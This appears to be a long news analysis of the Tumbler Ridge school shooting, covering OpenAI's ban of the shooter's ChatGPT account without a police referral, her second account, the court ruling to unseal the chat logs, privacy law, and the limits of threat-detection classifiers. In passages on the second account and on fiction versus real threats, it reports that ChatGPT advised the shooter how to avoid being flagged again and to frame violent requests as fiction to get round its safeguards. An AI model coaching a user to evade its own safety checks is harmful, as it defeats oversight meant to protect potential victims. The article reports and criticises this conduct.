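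The shooter told the truth about her age, at least at first. She was 18 when she died, so she was 15 or 16 when the chats began in August 2023 and 17 or 18 when OpenAI banned the first account. She was legally a minor throughout, because people come of age at 19 in British Columbia. This could especially help the province, which accuses OpenAI of promising protections for minors that did not work.

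### The day of the attack

The shooter was still using ChatGPT on 10 February. Citing Follman's first article, Vennavally-Rao reported that her last exchanges with it were about when shootings tend to happen during the school day and the timing of well-known attacks.

A student or a journalist might ask the same questions, so someone who saw only those messages would have had little reason for alarm. A system that could connect them with the months of violent fantasies would have had much more evidence to work with. But OpenAI would have had very little time to act that day, and it says it had not yet linked this account to the user it had banned.

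Some details of the attack had also come up earlier in the chats, according to 凤凰网, though its summary does not identify them. If the shooter had named the school or one of her victims, the plaintiffs could argue that the chats pointed to a particular place or person in danger. A more general resemblance, such as a similar type of gun, would be weaker evidence, because it would also fit many violent stories by people who never hurt anyone.

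### The second account already existed

Most news reports, including Dupré's, said that the shooter opened a new account after the ban. The December analysis contradicts this. 凤凰网 reported that she returned to ChatGPT two days after the ban using another account she already had, and continued similar conversations for months.

OpenAI's statement in February was ambiguous. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reported that O'Leary said the shooter had somehow evaded systems meant to stop banned users from creating new accounts. If the second account was older than the ban, a check on new sign-ups could not have caught it, and OpenAI would have had to compare the banned account with existing accounts.

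If the shooter was already having violent conversations on her other account before the June 2025 ban, OpenAI reviewers who linked the two accounts would have had more evidence when deciding whether to call the police. It is not yet clear how much she had used that account by then.

After the ban, the shooter used a second account to tell ChatGPT what had happened to her first. ChatGPT reportedly explained why OpenAI had flagged the content and advised her on how to avoid another flag. If that is right, the second account contained at least one strong clue, in her own words, that she was a banned user who had come back.

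## Who may see the chat logs?

The RCMP has had the shooter's second account since soon after the attack. The plaintiffs' lawyers have evidently read at least some of the logs, because they asked Judge Corley to black out parts of them. OpenAI refused to give the chats to the government of British Columbia before the province sued, and the company is still fighting a demand from the province's privacy commissioner. The public is due to see most of the logs on 8 December.

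### Police, province and plaintiffs

In February an RCMP spokesman said investigators were going through electronic devices, social media and the shooter's online activities, according to the summary of the Vancouver Sun report. The force has not said whether it has every conversation from both accounts, or whether OpenAI provided them voluntarily or under a court order. Police usually keep such material to themselves during an investigation, so the families learned nothing from it.

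The province also asked for the records, and OpenAI refused. "We should all be asking them why," Niki Sharma told reporters on the day she announced the province's suit, Weichel reported. In a statement that day, OpenAI said it remained committed to working with governments and law enforcement but did not explain the refusal. The province had been preparing to sue since at least July, and few companies give evidence to a likely opponent before a court orders them to.

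A lawsuit gives people a stronger way to ask for chat logs, because each side in an American civil case can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. The public normally has no right to see these documents unless someone files them with the court to support an argument. The dispute before Judge Corley was about chats already in the court's files. OpenAI asked to keep them from the public, a request McIntyre reported in November along with the motion to throw out the suits.

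### The privacy commissioner's investigation

British Columbia's Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner enforces the Personal Information Protection Act, the provincial law on how businesses handle people's data. After press reports linked ChatGPT to the shootings, the office asked OpenAI about its policies and practices and about the shooter's interactions with its applications. OpenAI did not comply, according to Noovo Info's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026). The office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the information.

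OpenAI then applied to the B.C. Supreme Court for judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body acted reasonably and within its powers. The office (OIPC) announced the challenge on 27 October, according to its *Newsroom*, and the press reported it three days later.

The investigation concerns ChatGPT's use of personal information in its answers, such as details from online posts or other users' chats, and has little to do with whether OpenAI should have called the police. The commissioner's office wants to know whether using personal information this way is appropriate, given that the answers might influence how someone behaves, Noovo Info reported. The Act lets a business use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances. The commissioner may end up applying that test to how a chatbot's replies affected a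 teenager who went on to kill eight people.

OpenAI did not immediately comment on its challenge. If it argues that a provincial agency has no power over a Californian company, it will have to address a December 2024 decision in which the same court upheld the commissioner's order against Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition firm. If OpenAI loses, the public still won't be able to read the chats through the commissioner, because the Act requires the commissioner's staff to keep most of what they collect confidential, though they can publish their findings.

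The office had already investigated ChatGPT with the federal, Quebec and Alberta regulators. That inquiry began in 2023, long before the attack, and is separate from the one that OpenAI is now contesting. The regulators published their findings on 6 May 2026 in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026).

### Why Judge Corley refused to seal the logs

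American court records are open unless a judge has a good reason to close them. Federal judges in California follow *Kamakana v. City and County of Honolulu*, a 2006 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. They start from a "strong presumption in favor of access", a phrase from *Kamakana* quoted in *May v. Google LLC*, a ruling from the same federal district as the Tumbler Ridge cases.

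The standard for overcoming that presumption depends on why the document was filed. If it accompanies a minor procedural motion, "good cause" is enough to seal it. If the motion has more than a loose connection to the merits of the case, the party that wants secrecy must give compelling reasons, supported by specific facts, that outweigh the public's interest in seeing the document. Protecting trade secrets can be a compelling reason, but avoiding embarrassment or further lawsuits is not enough by itself.

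Corley applied the stricter test and found that OpenAI and Altman had not "met their burden", The Canadian Press reported. They had asked for a blanket seal, which she thought "particularly inappropriate" when the press had already published so much of the material. Nobody from British Columbia supported their request. A request with better support succeeded in *May v. Google LLC*, where the judge sealed the material that the defendants had identified in their motion, after the plaintiff, whose material it was, filed a declaration in support.

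Two of its three reported arguments failed for that lack of support. One was that the RCMP was still investigating. An open investigation can justify secrecy, since publicity may warn a suspect or influence a witness's memory, and the criminal case against Bryant makes that concern more plausible. But a judge needs someone who knows the investigation to explain the danger. The RCMP had not asked for sealing, and the province opposed it. In Kamakana, the US government tried to keep police files sealed by making general claims about confidentiality, and the Ninth Circuit rejected those claims as too vague.

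OpenAI also invoked British Columbia's privacy law on how online platforms use personal information. Corley called this a "vague reference". She noted that no person or body in the province had asserted a privacy interest, though the motions had been pending for more than a month.

A more detailed argument might also have failed. The Personal Information Protection Act allows a business to disclose information when a court with the power to compel disclosure orders it, and Canadian courts presume that their proceedings are open to the public. In Sherman Estate v. Donovan (2021), the Supreme Court of Canada refused to seal the estate files of a murdered Toronto couple, although it accepted that a serious threat to someone's dignity could justify sealing. Relying on the Act in San Francisco was also awkward for OpenAI because it was resisting the regulator who enforces it.

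### The Stored Communications Act

OpenAI's remaining argument was that the Stored Communications Act protected the chats. Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. The finding may matter well beyond Tumbler Ridge, because the Act is the main federal law on when an internet company may reveal what its users write.

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, when few people had email. It bars two types of business from disclosing the contents of their users' communications. One is an "electronic communication service", which lets people send and receive messages, as an email provider does. The other is a "remote computing service", which stores or processes data for its customers, as a cloud-storage company does. Police generally need a warrant to get the contents from either. Courts have read the Act to mean that private litigants cannot use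 an ordinary subpoena to get the contents from a provider.

A provider may, however, disclose a message if the sender or the recipient consents, or if disclosure is necessary to run the service or protect the provider's own rights or property. It may also report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States.

The emergency exception is the relevant one for June 2025. A provider may disclose messages to a "governmental entity" if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The Act permits this but does not require it, so a company that says nothing does not break the law. Because the exception depends on the provider's good-faith belief, a company that mistakes a violent short story for a plan and calls the police can still rely on it.

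The Act defines a governmental entity as an American federal, state or local body. Read literally, the exception would not have let OpenAI send the shooter's messages directly to the RCMP, though it could have sent them to the FBI, which could have contacted Canadian authorities. But the Act lets providers give subscriber details, such as a name and address, to foreign police. Even on the strictest reading, then, OpenAI could have told the RCMP who the user was.

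All of this assumes that the Act covers ChatGPT, which is doubtful. Its drafters had in mind companies that carry or store messages between other people, whereas a ChatGPT user exchanges messages with OpenAI's own program. In Crowley v. CyberSource (2001), a judge in the same federal district held that receiving information from customers did not make Amazon an electronic communication service. By that reasoning, OpenAI looks more like the recipient of the shooter's messages than their carrier, and a recipient can consent to disclosure.

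OpenAI has a better argument that ChatGPT is a remote computing service, since it processes what users type and stores their past conversations. But the Act protects the contents held by such a service only if the provider is not authorized to use them for anything except storage and processing. By default, OpenAI trains its models on ordinary users' conversations. A California appeals court held in Snap v. Superior Court (2024) that the social media companies Snap and Meta fell outside the Act because they used people's content for their own business purposes. The state's supreme court then agreed to review that decision.

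The Act restrains providers rather than courts, so even if it did apply, OpenAI would still have had to explain why the Act stopped a judge from opening documents already in her files.

Corley held only that OpenAI, which had the burden of proof, had not shown that the Act covers ChatGPT, so another judge who heard a fuller argument could rule differently. If courts settle on the view that the Act does not cover ChatGPT, its users will lack a protection that email users have had for forty years, and will depend more on OpenAI's privacy policy and on other laws. OpenAI would also be unable to cite the Act as a reason for not calling the RCMP. O'Leary did not give that reason in her letter to the Canadian government, and instead attributed the missing referral to OpenAI's own threshold.

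### What stays hidden

Corley granted only narrow redactions, which the plaintiffs had requested. The main one covers the conversations about making explosives and other weapons, because anyone who read the court file could use any working instructions in them.

Those conversations are being withheld in full for now. The two sides must discuss a narrower proposal, which might hide only the dangerous details and leave the rest readable, including any refusals. In the meantime, the public cannot see some of the exchanges most relevant to the claim that ChatGPT gave the shooter tactical advice.

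She also denied the plaintiffs' request to redact "potential minor sexual content". The suits are partly about how ChatGPT treated a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems, and redacting those exchanges would have hidden the conduct at issue. The decision is still hard to be comfortable with, because the plaintiffs gain from openness almost everywhere else in this dispute and yet thought this material should stay private.

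### The case for privacy

The shooter wrote some of these messages at 15 or 16. If she had written them to a psychotherapist, American federal courts would have treated them as privileged under the Supreme Court's decision in Jaffee v. Redmond (1996), and a litigant would have had great trouble obtaining them. Messages to a chatbot have no such privilege. Altman argued in 2025 that conversations with AI should have a similar protection. His company would benefit from one, but people do confide in ChatGPT, and many probably assume that nobody else will read what they type.

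The shooter's relatives and anyone else she wrote about, such as a classmate, have privacy interests too. American law gives the dead little privacy, but in National Archives v. Favish (2004) the Supreme Court let the government withhold photographs of a dead official's body to protect his family's privacy. That case concerned a request for government records, so it would not control a dispute over court filings. The shooter killed her mother, who might otherwise have spoken for her, and other relatives may be reluctant to come forward. The lack of an objection is therefore weaker evidence than usual that nobody minds.

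Privacy law can prevent relatives from seeing a dead person's messages. In 2012 a federal court in California, relying on the Stored Communications Act, refused to make Facebook give a dead woman's messages to her family, who hoped her account would help show that she had not killed herself. But in Ajemian v. Yahoo (2017), Massachusetts' highest court held that the people administering a dead man's estate could consent to disclosure on his behalf.

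For other ChatGPT users, the bigger case is in New York, where news organisations are suing OpenAI over copyright. In November 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chat logs belonging to people with no part in the dispute. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) called disclosure on that scale "irreconcilable" with the rule that discovery must be proportionate, and quoted the court's acknowledgement that users' privacy concerns were "sincere".

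OpenAI lost there as well. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the magistrate judge thought three safeguards were enough: a sample of 20 million logs instead of tens of billions, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting how the lawyers could use the logs.

None of these would help much with the shooter's chats, because her name is already attached to them and a protective order would defeat the purpose of opening the court file. But Corley's ruling exposes only one user's accounts, which are central to the lawsuits. Someone who uses ChatGPT for tax questions or a bad breakup has more reason to worry about the New York case, where the logs came from a sample of users.

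Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users have filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI lets "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. They have not proved this. Their objection to the reviews is in tension with the Tumbler Ridge complaints, which accuse OpenAI of doing too little with what its reviewers saw.

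Apart from privacy, another argument for secrecy is the risk of encouraging imitators, which people who study mass shootings worry is an effect of publishing a killer's words. The shooter also reportedly wanted to be notorious. These concerns would be a reason for newspapers to quote the logs sparingly, but they are a weaker reason to keep the logs from the public entirely, because the logs also record how ChatGPT answered her.

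### Could OpenAI still stop the release?

As of 6 December, there were no reports of an appeal or of a stay, an order suspending the ruling while a higher court considers it. OpenAI normally has 30 days to appeal, but in practice it has much less time, because Corley ruled on a Thursday and set the release for the following Tuesday. An appeal after the release would be almost pointless, since a court could not undo the disclosure.

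To stop the release, OpenAI would have to ask Corley for a stay, then the Ninth Circuit if she refused. It would need to show that it had a reasonable chance of winning the appeal and that publication would do harm that no later ruling could repair. The harm is easier to show, although the press has already printed some of the worst exchanges.

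## Why did OpenAI ban the account but not call the police?

OpenAI says it banned the account because the shooter's messages broke its rules, but did not call the police because the messages did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, its threshold for doing so. The plaintiffs say that the company's investigators wanted to call the RCMP and that executives overruled them to protect the business. Both sides agree on much of the sequence of events in June 2025, but disagree about who decided not to call the police and why. No internal record of that decision has become public.

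### From the flag to the ban

OpenAI has confirmed that software was the first to flag the account. The plaintiffs' description of the flag became more specific over the summer, going from "planning" in Gebala's complaint to "attack planning" in the September complaints. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) quotes the later phrase. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed either wording.

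Employees then read the messages. The plaintiffs say these employees were OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team, Bond reported. Kwon has said that this team and the legal department both report to him. It is not clear how much of the account the employees read. O’Leary wrote only that the company judged the case on "what we could see at that time". The shooter's chats went back to August 2023, and a few days of gun scenarios would look worse to a reviewer who had found earlier ones in the same account. By April 2026, reviewers were considering the surrounding conversation and a user's behaviour over time, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The company has not said whether they did so in June 2025.

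Most of what is known about OpenAI's internal debate comes from anonymous sources in The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). They said that about a dozen employees took part, and that some of them saw the shooter's writing as a sign of possible real violence and urged their leaders to alert Canadian police. OpenAI has told reporters that it considered alerting the Canadian authorities, according to the summary of the Vancouver Sun report. It has not confirmed how many people took part in the debate or what any of them recommended.

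The plaintiffs allege that the investigators, as a team, concluded that the chats "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended contacting the RCMP, Bond reported. The newspaper's sources said only that some employees wanted to call the police. A jury would probably care about the difference, because an executive who rejects the considered advice of specialists looks much worse than one who settles an argument among staff.

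OpenAI's leaders decided not to call the police, according to the newspaper's sources, and the company banned the account. OpenAI has not said publicly who made the decision, on which day in June they made it, or whether anyone wrote down the reasons.

The reviewers probably had no ready channel to the police in June 2025, which may also have discouraged a report. When OpenAI wanted to reach the RCMP in February 2026, it asked the provincial government for a contact, and O'Leary later promised to set up direct points of contact with Canadian police. OpenAI has not given the lack of a contact as a reason, and it would be a weak one, since anyone can telephone the RCMP.

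### What "credible and imminent" required

The closest thing to a published version of the test is in OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), a post mostly about users in mental distress. OpenAI wrote that when it detected users "who are planning to harm others", it sent their conversations to "a small team trained on our usage policies", which could ban accounts. If the reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", the company wrote, "we may refer it to law enforcement".

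The word "may" left OpenAI free to stay silent even when a case met the test.

OpenAI published the post about two months after the ban and more than five months before the attack, so it did not write the post to defend itself over Tumbler Ridge. That makes the post decent evidence that the company was using some test of imminence in 2025. It is weaker evidence of the exact rule in June, because the passage does not include the word "credible", and the fuller phrase, "credible and imminent", comes from what OpenAI said after the attack.

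OpenAI has not publicly explained how its reviewers defined "credible" or "imminent". In ordinary use, a threat is credible if there is good reason to think the person means it and could carry it out, and it is imminent if it is about to happen. The best clue to how reviewers applied the test is O'Leary's description of how OpenAI has since loosened it. She wrote that the newer criteria allow for a user who does not discuss "the target, means, and timing of planned violence". This implies that reviewers had previously looked for those details, and that a case without them was unlikely to meet the test.

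Suppose a user spends several days describing shootings at a school. They mention a type of gun but never name the school, a date or a person they want to hurt. A reviewer might find the messages disturbing and be sure they broke the rules. But the messages don't include a target or date, so the reviewer would struggle to show that anything was about to happen. Someone writing a violent novel might produce much the same text. The reviewer could then ban the user and close the case, which is roughly what OpenAI says its staff did with the shooter.

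The test is also much less useful for someone who is moving towards violence over many months than for someone who is about to leave the house with a gun. Specialists in threat assessment try to recognise that slower pattern. The attack came eight months after the June 2025 review, so it was not imminent at the time in the ordinary sense of the word. Even a reviewer who had predicted the exact date of the attack could still have concluded that the case did not meet the test.

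The plaintiffs say the investigators found a credible threat, while O'Leary wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". Both statements would be true if the reviewers believed that the shooter was dangerous but saw no sign that she would act soon. A few days before O'Leary wrote this, OpenAI's spokeswoman had described the test as one of *risk*. "Planning" is narrower, because a person can be a serious risk without having typed out a plan.

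OpenAI has not said where it got the test. It resembles the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, and a company lawyer in San Francisco might start from that language. But Congress did not write the exception to help companies judge which users are dangerous.

OpenAI also wrote in the August post that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, and this rule may have mattered. It is easy to defend when a user is a danger only to themselves, but Mother Jones reported that suicidality is a core factor in many mass shootings. A reviewer who treats suicidal messages as private may therefore be disregarding a warning sign of violence against others. The shooter's later chats covered both subjects, but it isn't known whether the ones under review in June did.

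O'Leary's admission that OpenAI would refer the same account to police under its newer criteria shows that the decision depended heavily on the definition, but not that anyone misapplied the old one. The plaintiffs may also have trouble using the admission at trial. Federal courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a defendant's later safety improvements to prove negligence, because that could discourage companies from making them promptly.

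### Two explanations for the decision

| | OpenAI | The plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | It has named nobody, but says the investigators report to Kwon | Lehane or someone under him, with Altman's approval |
| Why | The case fell below the threshold, which takes account of privacy and the harm of needless police visits | Leaders feared setting a precedent, and bad publicity before a share sale |
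| Public evidence | The August 2025 post, O'Leary's letter and Kwon's statement | Unnamed sources on the staff's objections, and allegations about the motive |

OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a person and their family. Both concerns are real. Many people would stop confiding in ChatGPT if they thought a dark joke could bring police to their door. Such visits can also be fatal. In June 2020, a police officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, shot and killed Chantel Moore, 26, during a visit to check that she was safe.

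But these are reasons for a high threshold in general, and OpenAI has not said how it weighed them in the shooter's case or whether anyone in the debate raised them. A police visit would hardly have been new to her family, since officers had already been to the home several times over mental-health concerns and had once temporarily removed guns. OpenAI's reviewers presumably did not know about the visits, or that the person describing gun violence lived in a house where there had been guns. If OpenAI had reported her, the RCMP could have connected the descriptions with the guns, although it is much less certain that officers would then have prevented the attack.

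The plaintiffs offer several explanations, some more convincing than others. In April the families alleged that OpenAI's leaders worried about setting a precedent. If the company reported this user, it would have to report others like her, and would need the staff to do it. This is plausible and close to what OpenAI says, because any company that sets a threshold is deciding how many cases it is prepared to refer. OpenAI would probably call this consistency rather than fear of a precedent, but a court may care more about whether the threshold was reasonable than about which description is fairer.

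The allegation that OpenAI feared bad publicity before a share sale is harder to accept without documents. A company can usually refer a user to the police quietly, and a single call to the RCMP about a teenager in a small town would probably not have reached the newspapers. The risk of publicity would have been greater if OpenAI had begun referring many users and people had learned that it was passing their conversations to the police. Executives who want a share sale to go well have a motive to avoid bad publicity, but most companies have a similar motive most of the time, so the plaintiffs would need a message or a witness connecting it to this decision.

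In September the plaintiffs added the more specific claim that Lehane's global affairs team overrode the investigators. If that team, which handles public relations and politics, made the decision, the threshold looks more like an excuse. Jay Edelson, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, told Bond that Lehane was thinking about the political and public-relations fallout instead of the community's safety. Edelson is arguing his own case, and neither Bond nor Claims Journal reported a document or a named witness to support his account. The plaintiffs also seem not to know what the executives were thinking, since they allege that OpenAI either ignored the risk of deaths or accepted it.

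Kwon's denial was unusually direct. He said that Lehane had no part in the "original referral decision" and that it was "completely untrue" that political or public-relations factors were at play. This counts a little in his favour, because an internal email contradicting him would do OpenAI a lot of damage, and its lawyers will have known that when he made the statement. But Kwon was not under oath, and he did not say who had made the decision. In the passages that Bond and Claims Journal quoted, he also did not deny that investigators had recommended calling the police. The investigators and the lawyers both report to Kwon, so the decision may have gone through his own part of the company, but he has not said whether it did.

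Three people outside the company, whom Mother Jones did not name, spoke to the magazine about the decision and gave different views. A source in Canadian law enforcement said that OpenAI seemed to be trying to limit its corporate risk: "Better to cut ties and have the person go use some alternative chatbot." A threat-assessment leader in American law enforcement described a more ordinary failure, in which worried people run into internal rules, consider the consequences of a wrongful report, and talk themselves out of reporting. A third source, who had direct knowledge of OpenAI's safety operations, said that its safety leaders take preventing harm very seriously. None of the three claimed to have taken part in the June debate.

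The second of these descriptions fits the known facts at least as well as either side's official version. It doesn't depend on a plot to protect the brand, and it explains how a dozen people could be alarmed enough to debate the case and still only close the account. It would not necessarily help OpenAI in court, because a company can be negligent without a bad motive.

### Did Altman approve it?

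The September plaintiffs allege that Altman and Lehane approve decisions about police referrals as a general practice, and that Altman ratified this one. So far these remain allegations. The Wall Street Journal's sources referred to "leaders" without naming any. In his letter to the town, Altman recognised "the harm and irreversible loss" that the community had suffered, but he did not say when he first heard of the account. Fortune reported that a spokesperson declined to add anything to the letter.

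In the statements quoted by Bond and Claims Journal, Kwon defended Lehane but said nothing about Altman's role. That omission means little, because the new allegation he was answering was mainly about Lehane. The claim that Altman generally approves police referrals should be easier to test. If he does, there should be records of his approval in other cases. If OpenAI can show that it regularly contacts the police without asking him, the plaintiffs will need another reason to think he was involved in this case.

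### How the shooter came to have a second account

OpenAI says that the shooter got past its controls for stopping banned users from returning. The plaintiffs allege that no such controls existed and that OpenAI's instructions told banned users how to come back. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* gives the second allegation some support, reporting that the company's customer service had encouraged users to return after deactivation.

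It would help to know whether those instructions were for users who had closed their own accounts or for users whose accounts OpenAI had closed. Telling the first group how to sign up again is ordinary customer service, but telling someone banned for violent messages would be very hard to defend. One failure does not prove that OpenAI had no controls for catching returning users. The company could answer the allegation by showing how many it caught in 2025, but it has not published a figure.

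According to a report in December, the shooter already had her second account when OpenAI banned the first, which makes both sides' versions less convincing. If the report is right, she did not need instructions on how to return, so the plaintiffs' complaint about those instructions has little to do with how she got back. OpenAI also cannot blame the failure on missing a new sign-up. In its April 2026 post, OpenAI wrote that a ban may include "banning other accounts of the same user". If that was already its practice in June 2025, the company should have looked for her other account on the day it closed the first.

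The second account would have been easier to find if it shared details with the first. Internet companies typically compare email addresses, phone numbers, payment details, devices and network addresses. A careful user can change most of these, but a teenager using the same laptop may not bother. OpenAI found the second account after the RCMP had published the shooter's name, which suggests that her name, or something the company could trace from it, was attached to the account. If the first account carried the same details, OpenAI could have made the match eight months earlier. The company has not said how it made the match in February. Staff would also search much harder for one person after a massacre than for an ordinary banned user.

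OpenAI had reason to expect that some banned users would come back. A threat-assessment specialist with decades of experience told Mother Jones that people often get around bans on various platforms and continue using them. In one recent case, the specialist said, a person evaded a ban, used a chatbot to write threatening material quickly, and sent it to victims from at least ten email accounts.

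It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's systems ever flagged the second account. The company says it was unaware of the account until after the attack, Bond reported, but software could have flagged the account without anyone connecting it to the banned user, and a reviewer could have dismissed the flag. In that case, OpenAI would have had a second chance to act, closer to the attack. If there was no flag, the plaintiffs will want to know why the system stopped flagging messages like the ones it caught in June. One possible reason is that ChatGPT had reportedly advised the shooter on how to avoid being flagged again.

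The logs due for release on 8 December should show what she wrote on both accounts, except for the passages Judge Corley has withheld. They may not settle this point, because OpenAI would normally keep flags and reviewers' notes in separate internal records, which the plaintiffs would have to obtain through discovery.

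## Can a company tell a real threat from fiction or idle talk?

The evidence so far suggests that companies can't reliably tell a real threat from fiction or idle talk. Software can find violent language among billions of messages, and trained reviewers can discard most of the harmless cases. But very few people who write about killing go on to kill anyone, so most of the users a company reported would probably never have attacked. This is a serious problem for every chatbot company, but it only partly explains what happened at OpenAI in June 2025, because people there had already read the shooter's messages and some of them reportedly wanted to call the police.

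### From a message to a police report

Detection usually starts with a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to score text. It might score one message at 0.2 for violence and another at 0.97. The company picks a threshold and flags everything above it. A lower threshold catches more of the dangerous users but also flags more harmless ones, such as novelists. In her February letter, O'Leary promised that OpenAI would periodically reassess the thresholds its systems use for violent activity.

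OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that, besides classifiers, it uses blocklists, hash-matching (which recognises copies of known files) and reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering). After the first human review, staff investigate a "limited subset" of cases more deeply, assessing the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI refers only some of those cases to the police.

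The system that flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter was only a few months old. On 1 January 2025, a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Five days earlier, he had asked ChatGPT about an explosive material, how much of it he could legally buy and where to get it along his route. An OpenAI investigator found those chats only after the police had named the soldier. The company then set up AutoInvestigator, an internal channel where software posts alerts about users whose chats seem to be getting more frightening, according to *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted by The Star.

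Such a system finds only what it is designed to look for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reported that OpenAI's investigators at first concentrated on fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, and did not search for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. OpenAI may still see little of what some users type, because more than nine million people use ChatGPT through paid business plans, whose terms mostly keep the company from seeing their chats. A source in the AI industry told Mother Jones that this was often "a total blind spot".

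The number of human reviewers is another limit. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read.

### Single messages and long patterns

Fazl Barez, a senior researcher at the University of Oxford who works on AI safety, told Al Jazeera that current models cannot "reliably" determine whether a conversation is hypothetical or likely to lead to harm, in an article reprinted in the Grenada Chronicle as *The chatbot murder guide* (2026). His examples include a crime writer working out a murder plot and a graduate student who asks about dangerous pathogens to learn how to control them. If the company sets its threshold for flagging conversations too low, it flags both.

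Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, described a third kind of false alarm in the article that The Star reprinted: researchers write convincing threats to test how a chatbot handles them. He still thinks a chat is in some ways easier to judge than a web search. Someone who types "how to bomb" into Google gives an investigator only three words to interpret, while a chatbot user may spend an hour explaining what they want and why.

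Dangerous people can also send messages that look harmless. The man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025 asked ChatGPT when the student union would be busiest, which many students might want to know. He also asked what happens in court to school shooters, and wrote about suicide. Three minutes before the shooting began, he asked how to take the safety off a shotgun. Mother Jones took these details from chat logs that a Tallahassee television station had obtained. A hunter might ask about the safety too, but would be unlikely to send all of these messages.

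In Kitson's summary, Barez therefore argues that a company can identify a credible threat only from behaviour across several sessions. The shooter's chats are an example. Her stories about mass shootings could have been fiction, and the photograph she uploaded of a home-made gun part could have come from a hobbyist, but together they are much more worrying. However, she uploaded the photograph in September 2025, so the reviewers in June could not have connected the two.

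Reading across sessions is of limited help in identifying fiction, because a novelist may also return to the same killings for months, ask about weapons and want to know how the victims would feel. A reviewer would have to look for places where the story matches the user's own life, such as a real school, a gun the user owns or a grievance against a named person. Labeling a request as fiction is weak evidence of innocence, since ChatGPT advised the shooter to frame violent requests as fictional to get round its safeguards, according to The Canadian Press.

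Banning a user early also works against this approach, because the company can no longer watch the pattern develop on that account. In an article on the shooter's online history, Allizandra Herberhold, a social worker who treats young people at risk of violence, recommends temporarily freezing an account and contacting investigators before removing it (Herberhold 2026, *The 'True Crime Community Stoplight Model'*).

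### Why most reports would be wrong

A false positive is a harmless user whom a detection system marks as dangerous. Arithmetic explains why there are so many, as the following example shows. Its numbers are all assumptions, chosen to be simple and, if anything, favorable to the technology.

Suppose a chatbot has one billion users, and 100 of them are planning an attack. A classifier catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, so it flags 90 planners and about a million other people. Human reviewers read all the flagged accounts and escalate 80% of the planners, which leaves 72, and 1% of the others, which leaves about 10,000. If the company calls the police about everyone the reviewers escalate, about one in 140 of those calls concerns someone who is planning an attack.

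Both stages are good at separating planners from other users. A planner is 900 times as likely as anyone else to be flagged (90% against 0.1%), and a flagged planner is 80 times as likely as another flagged user to get past the reviewers. Together, the two stages multiply the odds that a user is a planner by 900 × 80, or 72,000. But those odds started at only one in ten million, so they rise to just 0.0072 (72,000 divided by ten million), which is the ratio of 72 planners to 10,000 others. For half the calls to be right, the two stages together would have to be about 140 times better at telling the groups apart.

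Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter.

| Change to the assumptions | Planners reported | Others reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | about 10,000 | 0.7% |
| The classifier catches every planner | 80 | about 10,000 | 0.8% |
| Reviewers pass on every planner they see | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| The classifier wrongly flags 0.01%, not 0.1% | 72 | about 1,000 | 6.7% |
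| Reviewers pass on 0.1% of the others, not 1% | 72 | about 1,000 | 6.7% |
| 1,000 users are planning attacks, not 100 | 720 | about 10,000 | 6.7% |

Wrongly flagging fewer harmless users would greatly increase the share of reports that are right, while catching more planners would hardly change it. The share also depends heavily on the number of planners, which the company cannot control. If the classifier and the reviewers each made a tenth as many mistakes about harmless users, about 42% of the reports would be right.

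A company that wants fewer false flags usually has to raise the threshold, which means missing more planners. Say the stricter classifier flags only 0.01% of harmless users but catches 60% of the planners instead of 90%. The share of reports that are correct rises from 0.7% to about 4.6%, but the company now reports 48 planners instead of 72, so 24 more go unreported. A company that judges itself by how rarely it flags innocent people will tend to accept this trade-off.

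The assumed false-flag rate of 0.1% is plausible. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Violent talk may be more or less common, but disturbing conversations routinely occur on this scale.

Ten thousand mistaken reports would also be rare in any one place, because the users are spread across the world. If the figures in the example cover a year, there would be one mistaken report for every 100,000 users. Police in a town the size of Tumbler Ridge would get about one every forty years, even if every resident used the chatbot. Reviewing the flags looks affordable too. If each of the million flags took five minutes to read, about 45 full-time reviewers could read them all in a year, although the difficult cases would take far longer.

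A mistaken report may do no harm if police only check their records quietly, but it can do a lot of harm if they send armed officers to someone's door. Mike German, a former FBI agent who now campaigns for civil liberties, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring "produces lots of false alarms", and that police have often mishandled the reports they do receive. A report about someone with no plan to attack may still be useful if that person needs help.

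### Does rarity explain the decision in June 2025?

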